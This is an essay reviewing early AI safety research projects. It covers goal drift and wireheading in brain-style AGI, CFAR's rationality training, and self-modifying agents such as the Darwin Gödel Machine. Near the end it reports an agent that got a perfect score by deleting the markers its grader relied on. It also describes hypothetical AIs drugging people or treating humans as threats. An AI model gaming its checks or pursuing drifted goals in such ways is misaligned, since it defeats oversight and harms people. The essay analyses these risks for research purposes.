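That saving in effort matters because an agent also has to choose among possible actions. In Herd's account, the motivational system assigns a value to each possible action, and also to each line of thought, since no mind has time to follow them all. It can estimate this value by predicting an action's outcome and judging it against current goals, which psychologists call model-based choice. It can also rely on how well similar situations have turned out before, which they call model-free choice. Model-free choice takes far less computation,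 and people seem to use it for many decisions.

### When a goal's meaning changes

Designers could try to prevent motivational drift by fixing the system's goals in advance and never letting a cue become a goal. The system would then have to work out how every action affects the original goals, roughly as a goal-maximiser does. But Herd and colleagues argued that this approach makes another problem worse.

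A system that keeps learning also revises its concepts, and its goals are expressed in those concepts. Someone who believes in protecting pets might decide that cows are pets too, and start protecting cows. The goal sounds the same but now leads to different behaviour, a change called representational drift. This can happen even to a goal that seems precise. Designers might tell a machine to make diamonds and define a diamond by how its carbon atoms are bonded. Once the machine learns about quarks and deeper layers of physics, it may no longer apply that definition as the designers meant it.

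Human goals are much vaguer than that. An agent that began by making people happy in ordinary ways might later conclude that forcibly giving them heroin would work better. The robot in the care home could likewise learn some pharmacology and decide that sedating residents makes them comfortable. It would still be pursuing the goal its designers gave it, but interpreting that goal differently.

Herd and colleagues suspected that the process that makes people's motives drift also partly protects people from representational drift. They gave the example of a Christian who helps the poor because God commands it, and then stops believing in God. Such people often keep helping the poor, because helping has acquired a value of its own over the years. In the earlier example, the light likewise remains valuable for some time after the robot's idea of comfort has changed.

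This idea is attractive, but the evidence for it comes from familiar cases rather than measurements, and some people do change their moral views when they lose their faith. The result also depends on which associations form, since a system might keep valuing being thanked for helping the poor just as firmly as it might keep valuing the help itself.

The chapter also considers deliberate changes, in which an agent might alter its own reward system or arrange to see a pleasing simulation in place of the world. This is often called wireheading, after experiments that electrically stimulated the pleasure centres of animals' brains. Suppose you were offered an implant that would keep you in permanent bliss but still able to look after yourself. You would refuse if you judged the offer by your present goals, because you would stop caring about them, but you would accept if you simply added up future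 rewards. A brain-style system might decide by adding up rewards, and a superintelligent one could then see humans as a threat to its bliss.

Herd and colleagues ended with a dilemma between two broad designs:

| Problem | Brain-style system, in which cues can become goals | Fixed goals written in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Motivational drift | A continuing risk | Eliminated |
| Representational drift | Much reduced | Possibly catastrophic |
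| Wireheading | A continuing risk | Reduced |
| Cost of choosing actions | Low | Possibly too high to compete |

They leaned towards the brain-style design, partly because they thought it might be available much sooner. They also suggested a hybrid that would steer its thoughts by the quick model-free method but check actions against a full prediction of their results. The most original part of their work is the trade-off, in which a precaution against one kind of drift can increase another. The entries in the table are informed guesses about systems that nobody had built.

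### What happened to the simulations

The tests Herd promised in his grant proposal could have replaced some of that guesswork with evidence. He planned to run them on a neural-network model of human decision-making and on non-biological variations of it. Comparing the models could have shown whether letting cues become goals protects a system from representational drift, and what drawbacks it has.

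In its first year the project produced theory but no simulations. The Future of Life Institute reported that the base model was not yet mature, and that its developers were building it for another purpose, to study how the brain makes decisions. Herd and Jilk expected to do the computational work over the following two years and publish the results.

The project does not appear to have published any simulation results. The institute's profile lists none, and the chapter on goal change contains only arguments. *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, an essay Jilk wrote after the project, lists five earlier works by him and his collaborators, and none of their titles suggests a simulation study. Herd's *The alignment stability problem* (2023) cites the chapter as having set out the problem without really proposing solutions, and mentions no experiments. Herd may have run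 some privately, but the simplest explanation is that the empirical half of the project was never finished.

This is unsurprising, since the grant was only about $33,000 a year for three years and the work depended on a model that other research had to produce first. It was still a loss, because simulations could have measured quantities the theory leaves open, such as how quickly a cue's value fades when it stops predicting reward. Although a toy environment could not have settled how an AGI would behave, it could have shown whether the supposed trade-off appears even in a simple learner.

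### Reasoning about machines by analogy with people

The project's main ideas about safety appeared in July 2017, when Jilk, Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly published *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* in the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that human behaviour is relevant evidence about a machine that imitates the essential computations of human thought. Safety researchers often warn against anthropomorphism, or attributing human traits to things that are not human, because a machine built on unfamiliar principles might not feel gratitude or get bored, even if it sounds like a person. Jilk and his colleagues replied that this warning does not apply in the same way to a machine that imitates human thought, and that ignoring human behaviour would mean discarding most of what anyone knows about minds of that type.

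The argument holds only for the parts of human motivation that engineers copy. If they copy the way people learn from reward, what psychologists know about habit and addiction becomes relevant to the machine, but there is no reason to expect it to feel pity unless they also copy whatever produces pity. The paper used "neuromorphic" loosely. A note described DeepMind's deep learning methods as mainly neuromorphic, although they borrow from the brain's networks and not its full set of drives.

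Nick Bostrom and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that brain-inspired AI could be less safe than other kinds. A partial copy might lack safeguards that a whole brain has, and even a faithful copy might behave differently with new abilities in new surroundings. The 2017 paper countered that researchers would probably struggle to prove much about any AGI, so other designs had less of an advantage than their supporters thought. Steunebrink similarly distrusted proof. But this reply only weakens the case for other designs, because brain-inspired AI could be easier to understand by analogy and still be more dangerous.

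Jilk and his co-authors also proposed giving the machine basic drives that promote social interaction, which they thought might be essential to its intellectual development. Children pick up much of their language and knowledge by paying attention to faces, imitating adults and trying to make themselves understood. The same drives could make human company matter to the machine and so provide a foundation for friendly behaviour. If this is right, developers who cared only about capability would still have a reason to include the drives needed for safety.

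Much depends on which social drives designers include. A drive for company would give a machine a reason to seek people out, but it could also lead the machine to flatter or manipulate them to keep them close. Mammalian drives include rage as well as care, so designers would have to decide which parts of human nature to leave out and hope that the rest worked without them.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AGI, explains in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* that Jilk and his co-authors wanted researchers to work out the human social instincts and install them in an AI before its upbringing began. Their paper was more careful than the popular suggestion that people should simply raise an AI in a loving home. Byrnes agrees that the instincts should come first. People have sometimes raised wolves and chimpanzees with great affection, and it has often ended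 in serious injuries because the animals lacked the instincts that such an upbringing relies on. Steunebrink's plan to teach an artificial mind its values has the same weakness, since his system had no social instincts for the teaching to work on.

### How Jilk and Herd came to disagree

Jilk later made a bolder version of the argument in an essay he entered for a 2022 prize from the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation that had invited challenges to its views on AI. He wanted developers to build an AGI that was human-like throughout and raise it much like a child. He called this a "devil you know" strategy, because people have raised children for millennia but have no such experience with an alien mind.

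Jilk argued that refusing to build AGI was also unsafe. He cited an estimate that nuclear war has a 1% chance each year, or 54% by 2100. The Future Fund's figures implied a 9% chance of an AI catastrophe over the same period. He did not believe that governments could reduce the danger from nuclear and biological weapons enough, so he thought a well-aligned AGI might be humanity's only hope. He accepted that it would have to take some control over human institutions, and that people might have to get used to this.

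Jilk's entry also treats drift differently from the FLI project, which was to investigate whether a brain-style system could stay stable as it learned. Jilk now expected an AGI to change its goals repeatedly, as people do, and wrote that nobody could know what it would want, any more than parents can know what their children will want as adults. He saw changing goals as a strength, because a person who pursues one goal without mercy looks to us like a sociopath. He hoped that one lasting goal would be to preserve humanity.

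Readers of the entry found the central proposal underdeveloped. One asked why such an AGI would respond to its upbringing as a well-behaved child does. Another argued that small errors in copying a mind could be disastrous, and that human societies survive their dangerous members partly because other people can stop them. *Bounded Alignment*, a 2025 position paper, takes a milder view close to Jilk's. It argues that people should draw much more on what is known about animal and human intelligence when deciding what to expect of AGI and how to measure its safety.

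Herd slowly moved in the opposite direction. In the 2019 chapter, he and his co-authors had written that most people were arguably benevolent enough to use nearly unlimited power well. A few years later, in the discussion below *The alignment stability problem*, he still thought that an average person with great power and no enemies would probably help others, but he was not sure. In a note added to the post in September 2024, he said he now expected developers to build AGI that follows instructions before anyone tried to give it a full set of human values. People could then notice drift and correct it, but competing people would also be in charge of very powerful machines.

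Around the start of May 2025, Herd wrote in *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* that he still endorsed much of the 2017 paper's logic but not its "rather optimistic conclusions". He had only half agreed with those conclusions at the time, as a compromise with his co-authors. He still found it useful to compare AI with people, mainly as a warning, because people are capable, goal-directed, deceptive and sometimes very dangerous.

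In a comment below the post, written in May 2025 or later, he went further and said he no longer thought the paper's approach was adequate for aligning even a fairly human-like AGI. One reason was that such an AGI would probably lack human social instincts, because they are so hard to reverse-engineer. The other was that people are not reliably aligned outside their usual social setting, and an AGI would be outside it. Even within that setting, he wrote, people with normal instincts have taken part in genocide and slavery, out of self-interest, fear for their families or a wish to keep thinking well of themselves.

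His objection about instincts is the stronger of the two, and it uses the project's original premise to argue against the optimistic conclusion. Scientists know most about how the brain learns from reward, which would help make a machine capable, and least about the instincts that might make it kind. Engineers could therefore copy reward learning long before they can copy those instincts. People can also be intelligent without strong social instincts. Herd estimates that 5 to 10% of people are sociopathic or psychopathic, with social instincts that are weak or missing, and many of them are intelligent.

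The argument about social setting is harder to assess, because nobody has observed a person with the powers of an AGI. Jilk could reply that people behave badly largely because they are afraid or short of something, and that a secure machine would be neither. But an AGI would have no human body, no childhood among equals and possibly a much larger brain. Byrnes makes the same point about any AGI with human-like instincts. Designers therefore could not assume that the machine would behave as people do. They would need to know how instincts and experience combine to produce moral feelings, and no one has worked that out yet.

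Jilk's argument is more convincing as a comparison between kinds of AGI than as a promise of safety. If people could neither prove an AGI safe nor control it once it was running, a humanlike mind might well be a better gamble than an alien one. Jilk thinks any AGI would probably be uncontrollable. Herd now hopes that people can remain able to correct the AGI, which makes it less important to get its character right at the start.

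## The case for training AI researchers to reason better

Herd studied what motivations a brain-style machine might develop, while Anna Salamon's grant was about the people who would build and study such machines. She thought even very intelligent researchers were likely to reason badly about AI risks but could learn to do better.

The idea predated the grant. According to Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to find a way around the problem. CFAR ran its first workshops under that name the following year.

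### The argument and the promise

The project summary in Kumar's *AI Researcher Anna Salamon* (2016) is only a few sentences long. With one unstated premise filled in, the argument has four steps:

1. Researchers have to judge how dangerous advanced AI could be and what would make it safer, and they get little feedback on those judgements.
2. High intelligence does not protect people from the biases that distort such judgements.
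3. People can reduce their biases by studying them and practising ways to overcome them.
4. Researchers who reason better will do better work on alignment and pass their habits on to colleagues.

Salamon did not state the premise about feedback. She wrote only that some biases were especially likely to affect judgements about alignment, but a lack of feedback would explain why. A chess player who misjudges a position soon loses the game, while someone who overrates a plan for controlling a superintelligent machine may not find out until people depend on it.

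Salamon argued for training on the grounds that leaders in alignment research had found it crucial to know the research on bias and to practise overcoming it. She did not name these leaders, and the field was so small that her former colleagues at MIRI made up much of it.

The 45 students at the promised workshop would range from undergraduates to postdocs. Afterwards, CFAR would help them work together, spread the skills and discover new ones. The grant came to about $2,480 per student.

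### The workshop of September 2016

CFAR held a workshop that fits the description. *Four free CFAR programs on applied rationality and AI safety* invited students and researchers in machine learning to the San Francisco area from 30 August to 4 September 2016 for a four-day rationality workshop and a day of discussion about the long-term effects of AI. MIRI (2016) passed on the invitation in its May newsletter. In its impact report the next year, CFAR (2017) referred to the workshop as a past event and said its main aim was to make researchers more thoughtful and careful when they considered the effects of AI.

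Neither CFAR nor FLI seems to have said publicly that the grant paid for this event. Rice and Naik wondered whether the money had gone to the 2015 MIRI Summer Fellows programme, a three-week course that CFAR ran for possible safety researchers. That is unlikely, because MIRI funded the course and it ended in July 2015, before FLI paid out its grants. The machine-learning workshop was held in the right year for the right people, and it was free to attend.

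The workshop's results are harder to trace. CFAR does not appear to have published attendance figures, so outsiders cannot check whether 45 people came. Kumar's profile is dated 30 September 2016, almost four weeks after the workshop ended, but still describes it as a future event and lists no results. The Future of Life Institute also omits the workshop from its list of those funded by the grant programme. CFAR surveyed its former participants and held reunions for them, but there is no public sign of a separate effort to keep this group together.

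### What CFAR taught

CFAR's workshops taught a set of named techniques. Several appear in the case studies of former participants that CFAR (2017) published in January of that year.

In double crux, two people who disagree each look for a belief that would change their mind about the main question if it turned out to be false. Suppose one researcher wants to publish a new training method and another thinks publishing it is too dangerous. The first would give up the idea if rival laboratories were unlikely to discover the method for years, and the second would drop the objection if rivals were going to discover it within months. Their shared crux is how soon rivals will discover the method, so instead of arguing about publication, they can look up how quickly laboratories rediscovered similar methods in the past.

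Pre-hindsight starts with imagining that a plan has failed. A student who plans to finish her thesis by June pictures herself in July with it unfinished and asks what happened. If her first thought is that she was waiting for time on a shared computer, she can book the time now.

In goal factoring, a person lists everything an activity is supposed to achieve and looks for a better way to achieve each goal. A postdoc who spends every Sunday reviewing papers might find that he does it to keep up with the field, to please an editor and to avoid his own writing. He could keep up with the field through an hour-long reading group instead, and avoiding his writing is not a good reason to keep reviewing.

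Only double crux is mainly about finding out what is true. The other two are mostly about planning and motivation, which matter to a researcher but are not closely related to judging whether AI is dangerous.

### Whether able people need the training

A puzzle that CFAR gave its participants supports the claim that intelligence is not enough. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say they cannot tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried, and if she is not, Jack, who is married, is looking at her.

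Keys (2015), in *2015 Longitudinal Study*, reported that 39% of CFAR's participants solved the puzzle, compared with 14% in the psychologists' original study and 46% of respondents to a survey of LessWrong readers. Both self-selected groups did much better than the original sample, but most of their members still got the puzzle wrong. Keys also tested the participants for three better-known errors: overconfidence or underconfidence in one's answers, being swayed by an irrelevant number, and choosing differently when a question is worded differently. He found no significant sign of these errors, but his samples may have been too small to detect them.

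Readers argued about this step in the comments on Salamon's December 2016 post, *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*. One asked whether someone who had managed to learn a lot about AI was likely to be badly lacking in rationality. Another replied with a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped discover the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their projects will take. Kahneman and a team of experts were preparing a school course on judgement, and all of them guessed they would finish in about two years. One member then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished, and that the rest had all taken at least seven years.

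The story shows that an expert on a bias can still fall for it, which also makes it awkward evidence for a training programme. Kahneman fell for the planning fallacy after years of studying it, so four days of lessons may not protect a graduate student. The sceptical reader instead suggested that AI experts work with philosophers, much as doctors do in medical ethics. The reader thought that knowledge of a subject counts for far more than general thinking skills.

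### What controlled studies of training have found

Early attempts to train people out of their biases mostly failed, but some later ones did better. *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), by Carey Morewedge and colleagues, describes two experiments in which people either played a computer game designed to teach them about certain biases or watched a video on the same subject. One session of the game reduced the biases by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The tests covered the same biases as the lessons, so the experiments showed that the effect lasted but gave less evidence about whether it would extend to other biases.

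A later study by Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge tested whether the effect carried over to a decision outside the training. They trained 290 graduate students, either before or after the students worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Nobody told the students that the case was related to bias. Those trained beforehand were less likely to choose the worse option, which people tend to reach by looking only for evidence that confirms their first idea.

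Forecasting tournaments are the closest comparison to judgements about AI. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that, in each of four years, less than an hour of training in probability made volunteers' forecasts of world events 6 to 11% more accurate than untrained volunteers' forecasts.

This is good evidence that short training can work, and it makes Salamon's third step more plausible than Kahneman's story suggests. But the researchers in each of these studies could score the answers, because the forecasting questions were about events that would be settled fairly soon and the *Challenger* case had a known better choice. Salamon wanted to improve judgements that nobody can yet score, where the gains might be smaller or absent. The training also differed, since Morewedge and colleagues taught people about a few specific errors, while CFAR taught a broad mixture of methods for thinking,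 planning and handling emotions.

### CFAR's study of its own participants

Keys compared people's survey answers from about a week before a CFAR workshop with their answers about a year later. He invited 196 people who had attended workshops between February 2014 and April 2015, and 135 completed both surveys. He reported each change as an effect size, d, which measures the change relative to the usual spread between people. A d of 0.3 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to the 62nd.

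| Measure | Effect size (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| How often they found a useful new technique | 0.34 | Yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Belief in their ability to solve problems | 0.16 | Yes |
| The puzzle about Jack, Anne and George | 0.19 | No |
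| Satisfaction with friendships | 0.11 | No |
| Openness to new ideas | 0.06 | No |

Participants reported finding a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before the workshop. They heard about new techniques no more often than before, but tried more of them and kept a larger share. Their income and working hours did not change significantly.

The study had no control group, because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to come and then keep them away for a year. This leaves several other explanations for the gains. People may sign up for a self-improvement course when they feel stuck, and many would feel less stuck a year later anyway. The average participant was 27, an age when work often gets better. The 61 people who did not finish the second survey may have gained less than the rest. And people may describe themselves more favourably after spending four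 days at a workshop. Keys discussed all these problems, and noted that two of the gains, in emotional stability and in confidence in solving problems, matched the results of a small randomised trial that CFAR had run in 2012. That trial partly makes up for the lack of a control group, but CFAR thought it too small to be very informative and was slow to publish it.

The results on bias matter most to Salamon's argument, and they are the weakest part of the study. Keys gave each question to half the group before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, so that people couldn't answer from memory. The puzzle was solved by 34% of those who got it before the workshop and 43% of those who got it afterwards. With about 60 people in each half, the margin of error on that 9-point difference is about plus or minus 17 points, so the training could have helped a great deal or not at all. Keys found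 no measurable bias to reduce for the other three errors.

Keys wrote that the study did not focus on what participants believed or how well they reasoned about it. CFAR had tried to measure reasoning more directly in 2012 by interviewing people about intellectual topics and scoring their answers. The scores were unreliable and took a lot of work to produce, so CFAR gave up the method. It therefore had fair evidence that its participants' lives were improving, but almost none about their rationality.

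A commenter on Salamon's post who had attended one of the earliest workshops, in 2011, had a similar impression. He wrote that the training could help awkward young engineers build a social life and become 10 to 20% more productive, but he had hoped for conspicuous successes in every field and was very disappointed.

### Reasoning better and choosing AI safety

CFAR's *Metrics and Milestones*, a plan written for a grant application, gives the organization's two goals as directing competent people to important problems and making those people more skilled. A workshop could achieve one without the other. A student might make friends there and follow them into AI safety without reasoning any better. Under Salamon's argument, the success would instead be a student who learned to weigh evidence more carefully, concluded that the danger from AI is exaggerated and left to study malaria.

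CFAR's impact report mainly measured the other goal, moving people onto higher-impact paths. Its staff read former participants' survey answers and counted those who had moved from a worse path to a high-impact one and owed a significant part of the change to CFAR. They then rated the size of each change. By this measure, programmes focused on AI had about 3.3 times as much effect per participant as ordinary workshops. The figure combines the machine-learning workshop with the MIRI Summer Fellows programmes and a workshop on strategy, so it does not show how the machine-learning workshop did by itself. It also depends on what CFAR's staff considered important. People who chose a course on AI safety were more likely to take up such work anyway, and CFAR warned that its predictors of impact were not necessarily causes.

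CFAR wrote that it had "found it difficult to assess" how well the machine-learning workshop had taught the skills it was meant to teach. It found its influence easier to estimate when people changed careers than when they said they had become more effective.

The best evidence that better reasoning led to better alignment research comes from MIRI. According to CFAR's case studies, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, estimated that 5 to 10% of its research output was due to what his staff had gained from CFAR. He thought, for instance, that double crux had helped them work together. Soares knew the work well, but he had no comparison group and his organisation was closely tied to CFAR. Even if he was right, his estimate applies to people who were already committed to alignment and could keep practising with colleagues who knew the same methods. Few of the students at a one-off workshop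 would have had such colleagues when they returned to their laboratories.

### The argument over neutrality

On 3 December 2016, three months after the workshop, Salamon (2016) announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that CFAR would concentrate on AI safety. She wanted the organisation to have a simple mission that outsiders could understand. Some of those who objected also cared about AI safety, but they thought a neutral CFAR would attract a wider range of people, including some wary of an organisation with a cause.

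The former participant from 2011 had a deeper objection, that the new mission would damage the teaching. If CFAR's staff believed that AI risk was the most important problem, and mainly worked and socialized with people who agreed, they would be tempted to discover and promote only the methods of reasoning that led to that conclusion. They might also miss methods that a different kind of person would have found. He added that success would be hard to check. People can judge progress on global warming by looking up the world's temperature, but there is no such measure for AI risk, and experts whom CFAR had trained might be slow to tell it that it was failing. He was happy for CFAR to run special seminars for AI researchers, as it had just done, but did not want them to become its whole purpose.

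In her reply, Salamon promised that CFAR would give its students all the information they would want from their own point of view, even if the staff thought some of it misleading. It would introduce them to skilled thinkers on any side, let the students' own arguments develop wherever they led, and avoid any method that would work less well if people knew how it worked. Other readers defended the change by arguing that people can cooperate more easily when everyone knows that the others share their goal.

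The promise not to rely on hidden methods is a useful safeguard because it rules out the kind of manipulation that critics of a persuasive workshop would fear most. But it does not address the former participant's point that a group of like-minded people can narrow what they learn even if each of them is honest. Salamon's promises covered how CFAR would treat participants, but not how it would choose them.

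Salamon has since written that AI was a substantial motive for her even when it was absent from CFAR's official programme, and that it influenced whom she admitted and what she wanted in the curriculum. In the 2016 post she also acknowledged handling the matter badly with two colleagues who had joined in 2012 to build an organisation with no particular cause. She attributed this to poor planning rather than deviousness. The announcement for the machine-learning workshop was more open, stating that the programme was meant to help reduce existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

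### The same theory applied to school students

FLI funded a second project based on the same theory. It recommended $88,050 for Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, to run the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) for exceptionally gifted high-school students, such as competitors in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Steinhardt argued that AI's effect on society would depend on the character of the people in the field as well as the state of the technology, so the next generation of researchers should be thoughtful and concerned about safety.

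SPARC had a better chance of surviving than Salamon's workshop because it already existed. CFAR had helped to run it every summer since 2012, and according to *CFAR 2017 Retrospective* (2017) it mixed mathematics classes with classes like CFAR's own. It ran every year until at least 2019. A European version began in Oxford in 2016 and became a separate organisation in 2019. Because the grant helped to continue an existing programme, its effect is harder to isolate.

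Steinhardt was also more direct than Salamon about wanting to influence careers. His plan included lessons on choosing a career that does a lot of good, with AI safety research as a primary consideration, and two classes on the effects of AI on society. The worry that the teaching might not be neutral is stronger here, since a 16-year-old has fewer settled views than a doctoral student and less experience of persuasive adults. However, teenagers have more time to use what they learn and have not yet committed to a field. The drawback is a long wait, because a student who was 17 in the summer of 2016 would not have finished a doctorate until their mid-twenties.

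### CFAR after the change of focus

CFAR grew quickly at first, training 275 new people in 2017, up from 167 the year before. In 2018 it began running workshops with MIRI called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, which lasted about five days and combined rationality lessons with discussion of what the technical problems in AI safety were. Their design was close to that of the single workshop Salamon's grant had paid for, in September 2016, but CFAR and MIRI held eight of them in the first year. The two organisations also offered an 18-day summer course whose aims included better reasoning about the foundations of AI and "other philosophically tricky problems", according to *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open*.

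CFAR then ran into trouble largely unrelated to its theory of training. In 2018, after allegations of sexual harassment and manipulation against a member of the surrounding community, it disbanded the volunteer council that had handled disputes among former participants. CFAR said the council had made poor decisions and apologised for not supervising it properly. Rice and Naik record that CFAR held no fundraiser that year because of the controversy and ran short of money. Open Philanthropy made it a final grant in February 2020. When the pandemic stopped large gatherings a few weeks later, CFAR's staff took a sabbatical to read and decide what to do next.

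CFAR later returned with free workshops in Prague. *Applications are open for CFAR workshops in Prague this fall* called them experimental and said that staff and participants would build something together, whereas CFAR had previously sold a product. By 2026 Salamon and a new team had started again on a small scale, with a series of experimental workshops. They now call it "a" Center for Applied Rationality, which allows for other such centers.

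A donor to the new CFAR suggested that it was still missing something. People can now use AI systems to make rough estimates, plan backwards from a goal or mediate a disagreement, which are some of the skills CFAR used to teach. The donor admitted that AI sometimes aided real thinking and sometimes only fed delusions.

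## Whether AI took the path the projects assumed, and whether anyone used their work

The AI systems that people now use to make plans and settle disagreements are mostly large language models, which differ from both the machine Steunebrink wanted to raise and the one Herd wanted to study. The difference matters because each researcher's safety ideas relied on particular features of his machine. Steunebrink's teaching plan, for example, needed an agent that knew almost nothing at the start.

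### How language models differ from the two designs

A language model is a very large artificial neural network. Its developers train it on a huge collection of text, cut into short pieces called tokens. The network estimates how likely each token is to come next, and training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives the correct token a higher probability. To predict text well, a network has to learn grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. The developers then train it on examples of good answers and reward it for completing tasks.

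To turn the model into an agent, they add software that lets it use tools, keep notes and work in many steps. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write the result as a pair:

agent = (θ, Σ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and Σ for the scaffold, meaning the instructions, memory, tools and control software around the model. An agent can improve itself by changing either one. Changes to the weights are slow and affect everything the model does, while changes to the scaffold are quicker and easier to undo.

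| | EXPAI | Brain-style AGI | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A small seed that designers write by hand | Innate drives and a general ability to learn | Patterns learned from a vast amount of human writing |
| Form of its knowledge | Separate granules that people can read | Strengths of connections in a network | Weights that people can barely read, plus a readable scaffold |
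| Source of its goals | Drives and constraints that people set | Drives, plus cues that have become rewarding | Training and written instructions |
| When it learns | All the time | All the time | Mostly before release, and afterwards mainly through notes and other scaffold changes |

For EXPAI, the most important difference is when an agent learns its constraints. Steunebrink wanted people to teach them while the agent was still weak and ignorant. A language model has read about deception, weapons and rogue machines before anyone starts to train its values. The scaffold is closer to what he had in mind, because it consists of separate pieces of text and code that an agent can change one at a time.

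In a footnote to *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, Steunebrink and his co-authors called AERA a proof of concept and expected better EXPAI systems to supersede it. The leading systems of the next decade came instead from deep learning, which had been under-represented in the 2015 round.

Herd's assumptions fit somewhat better, because reward shapes language models too. In one common method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the training procedure compares each attempt with the average:

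advantage = reward − average reward

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the model is right in two of four attempts. The average is 0.5, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong one −0.5. Training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in the correct attempts. The formula has the same form as the brain's reward prediction error and creates a similar danger, since a model can learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward.

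The similarity has limits. Rewards would keep changing what a brain-style machine wanted for as long as it ran. A language model usually stops receiving rewards when its training ends, so developers can test a fixed version before they release it. It also has no hunger, fear or drive for company. Language models would count as neuromorphic by the loose standard that Jilk, Herd and their co-authors used in 2017, but the position paper *Bounded Alignment* describes them as products of statistics and decision theory rather than biology. Herd's theory of drift applies only to machines with lasting drives and continual learning, and most language models have neither.

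### Agents that keep the changes that pass a test

Steunebrink's idea that a machine can change itself without first proving the change good has held up much better than his architecture. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that rewrites its own code and evaluates each rewrite by its results. They dropped the original Gödel machine's requirement for proof because it is impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system is beneficial in most cases. For example, a new testing tool might help one language model but hinder another.

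The system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents that score well and have few working offspring, but any agent in the archive has a chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes one new feature.
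3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more. The most promising agents go on to a total of 200.

The language model inside the agent never changes. All the improvement comes from the scaffold.

The first agent solved 20% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from public software projects. After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' changes to themselves included adding more precise editing tools and making several attempts at a task, then choosing the best.

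Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. When the original agent made all the changes, and so never got better at making them, the SWE-bench score still reached 39%. Recursive self-improvement therefore added 11 of the 30 points gained. When the system kept no archive and always modified its latest working version, it reached only 23%.

The improvements partly carried over to other language models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during the run, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19% for the first agent. The best Polyglot agent raised the same model's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. This suggests that some of the changes suited one model or one set of tasks rather than coding in general.

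Steunebrink wanted every change to be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. The Darwin Gödel Machine meets these conditions unevenly:

| Property | EXPAI | Darwin Gödel Machine | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | A change adds or removes one granule | A change adds one feature, which may alter a lot of code | Partial |
| Additive | New granules sit beside old ones | The new agent sits beside its parent in the archive, but may replace code it inherited | Partial |
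| Tentative | A new granule makes silent predictions until it has earned a high enough score | A new agent works only on test tasks inside an isolated environment | Close |
| Rated over time | Every prediction updates the score | The agent gets a score from up to three rounds of tasks, which later experience does not update | Weak |
| Revertible | The system can suspend or delete a granule | The system can go back to any working agent in the archive | Close |

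Testing was necessary, since only 51% of the new agents could still edit code. But the experiment also gives a reason not to discard failures too quickly. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only immediate improvements would have lost that line. A version that always built on the highest-scoring agent reached 39.7%. AERA's rule falls between keeping failures and discarding them. It suspends a doubtful granule before deleting it, but a suspended granule can't contribute to plans.

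The larger difference is that EXPAI was supposed to have safety constraints it could not delete and teachers who tested whether it respected them, while the Darwin Gödel Machine selects for coding ability. Zhang and colleagues warned that if a benchmark leaves out safety, each generation could amplify the previous one's misalignment. They ran the agents in isolation, limited how long they could run and recorded every change, and they found no harmful behaviour in the coding runs.

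In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had never used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program relied on. EXPAI has the same problem, because a change can pass its test and still defeat the test's purpose. As a possible remedy, Zhang's team suggested a part of the system that the agent cannot modify and that can halt the rest. Steunebrink had wanted to protect an agent's drives and controller in a similar way.

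Later systems have moved closer to EXPAI in how they rate changes. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the performance of all its descendants, so the agent's rating can change long after its own tests end. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), by Changzhi Liu and colleagues, an agent compares how several agents handled the same task before modifying itself, whereas earlier systems usually looked at one agent's attempt. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 56.7% for the Huxley machine and 78.3% for the Mendel machine on the same 60 tasks, but the two machines used different language models, so the gap does not show how much the method contributed. The same paper mentions AIDE², which keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation, to guard against agents that learn to beat a known test.

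In another respect the field has moved away from EXPAI. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes newer systems, including Hyperagents, that can also edit their own self-modification procedure. This removes a limit on improvement, but it means these systems lack the kind of fixed controller that part of Steunebrink's safety case depended on.

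### Teaching values to a language model

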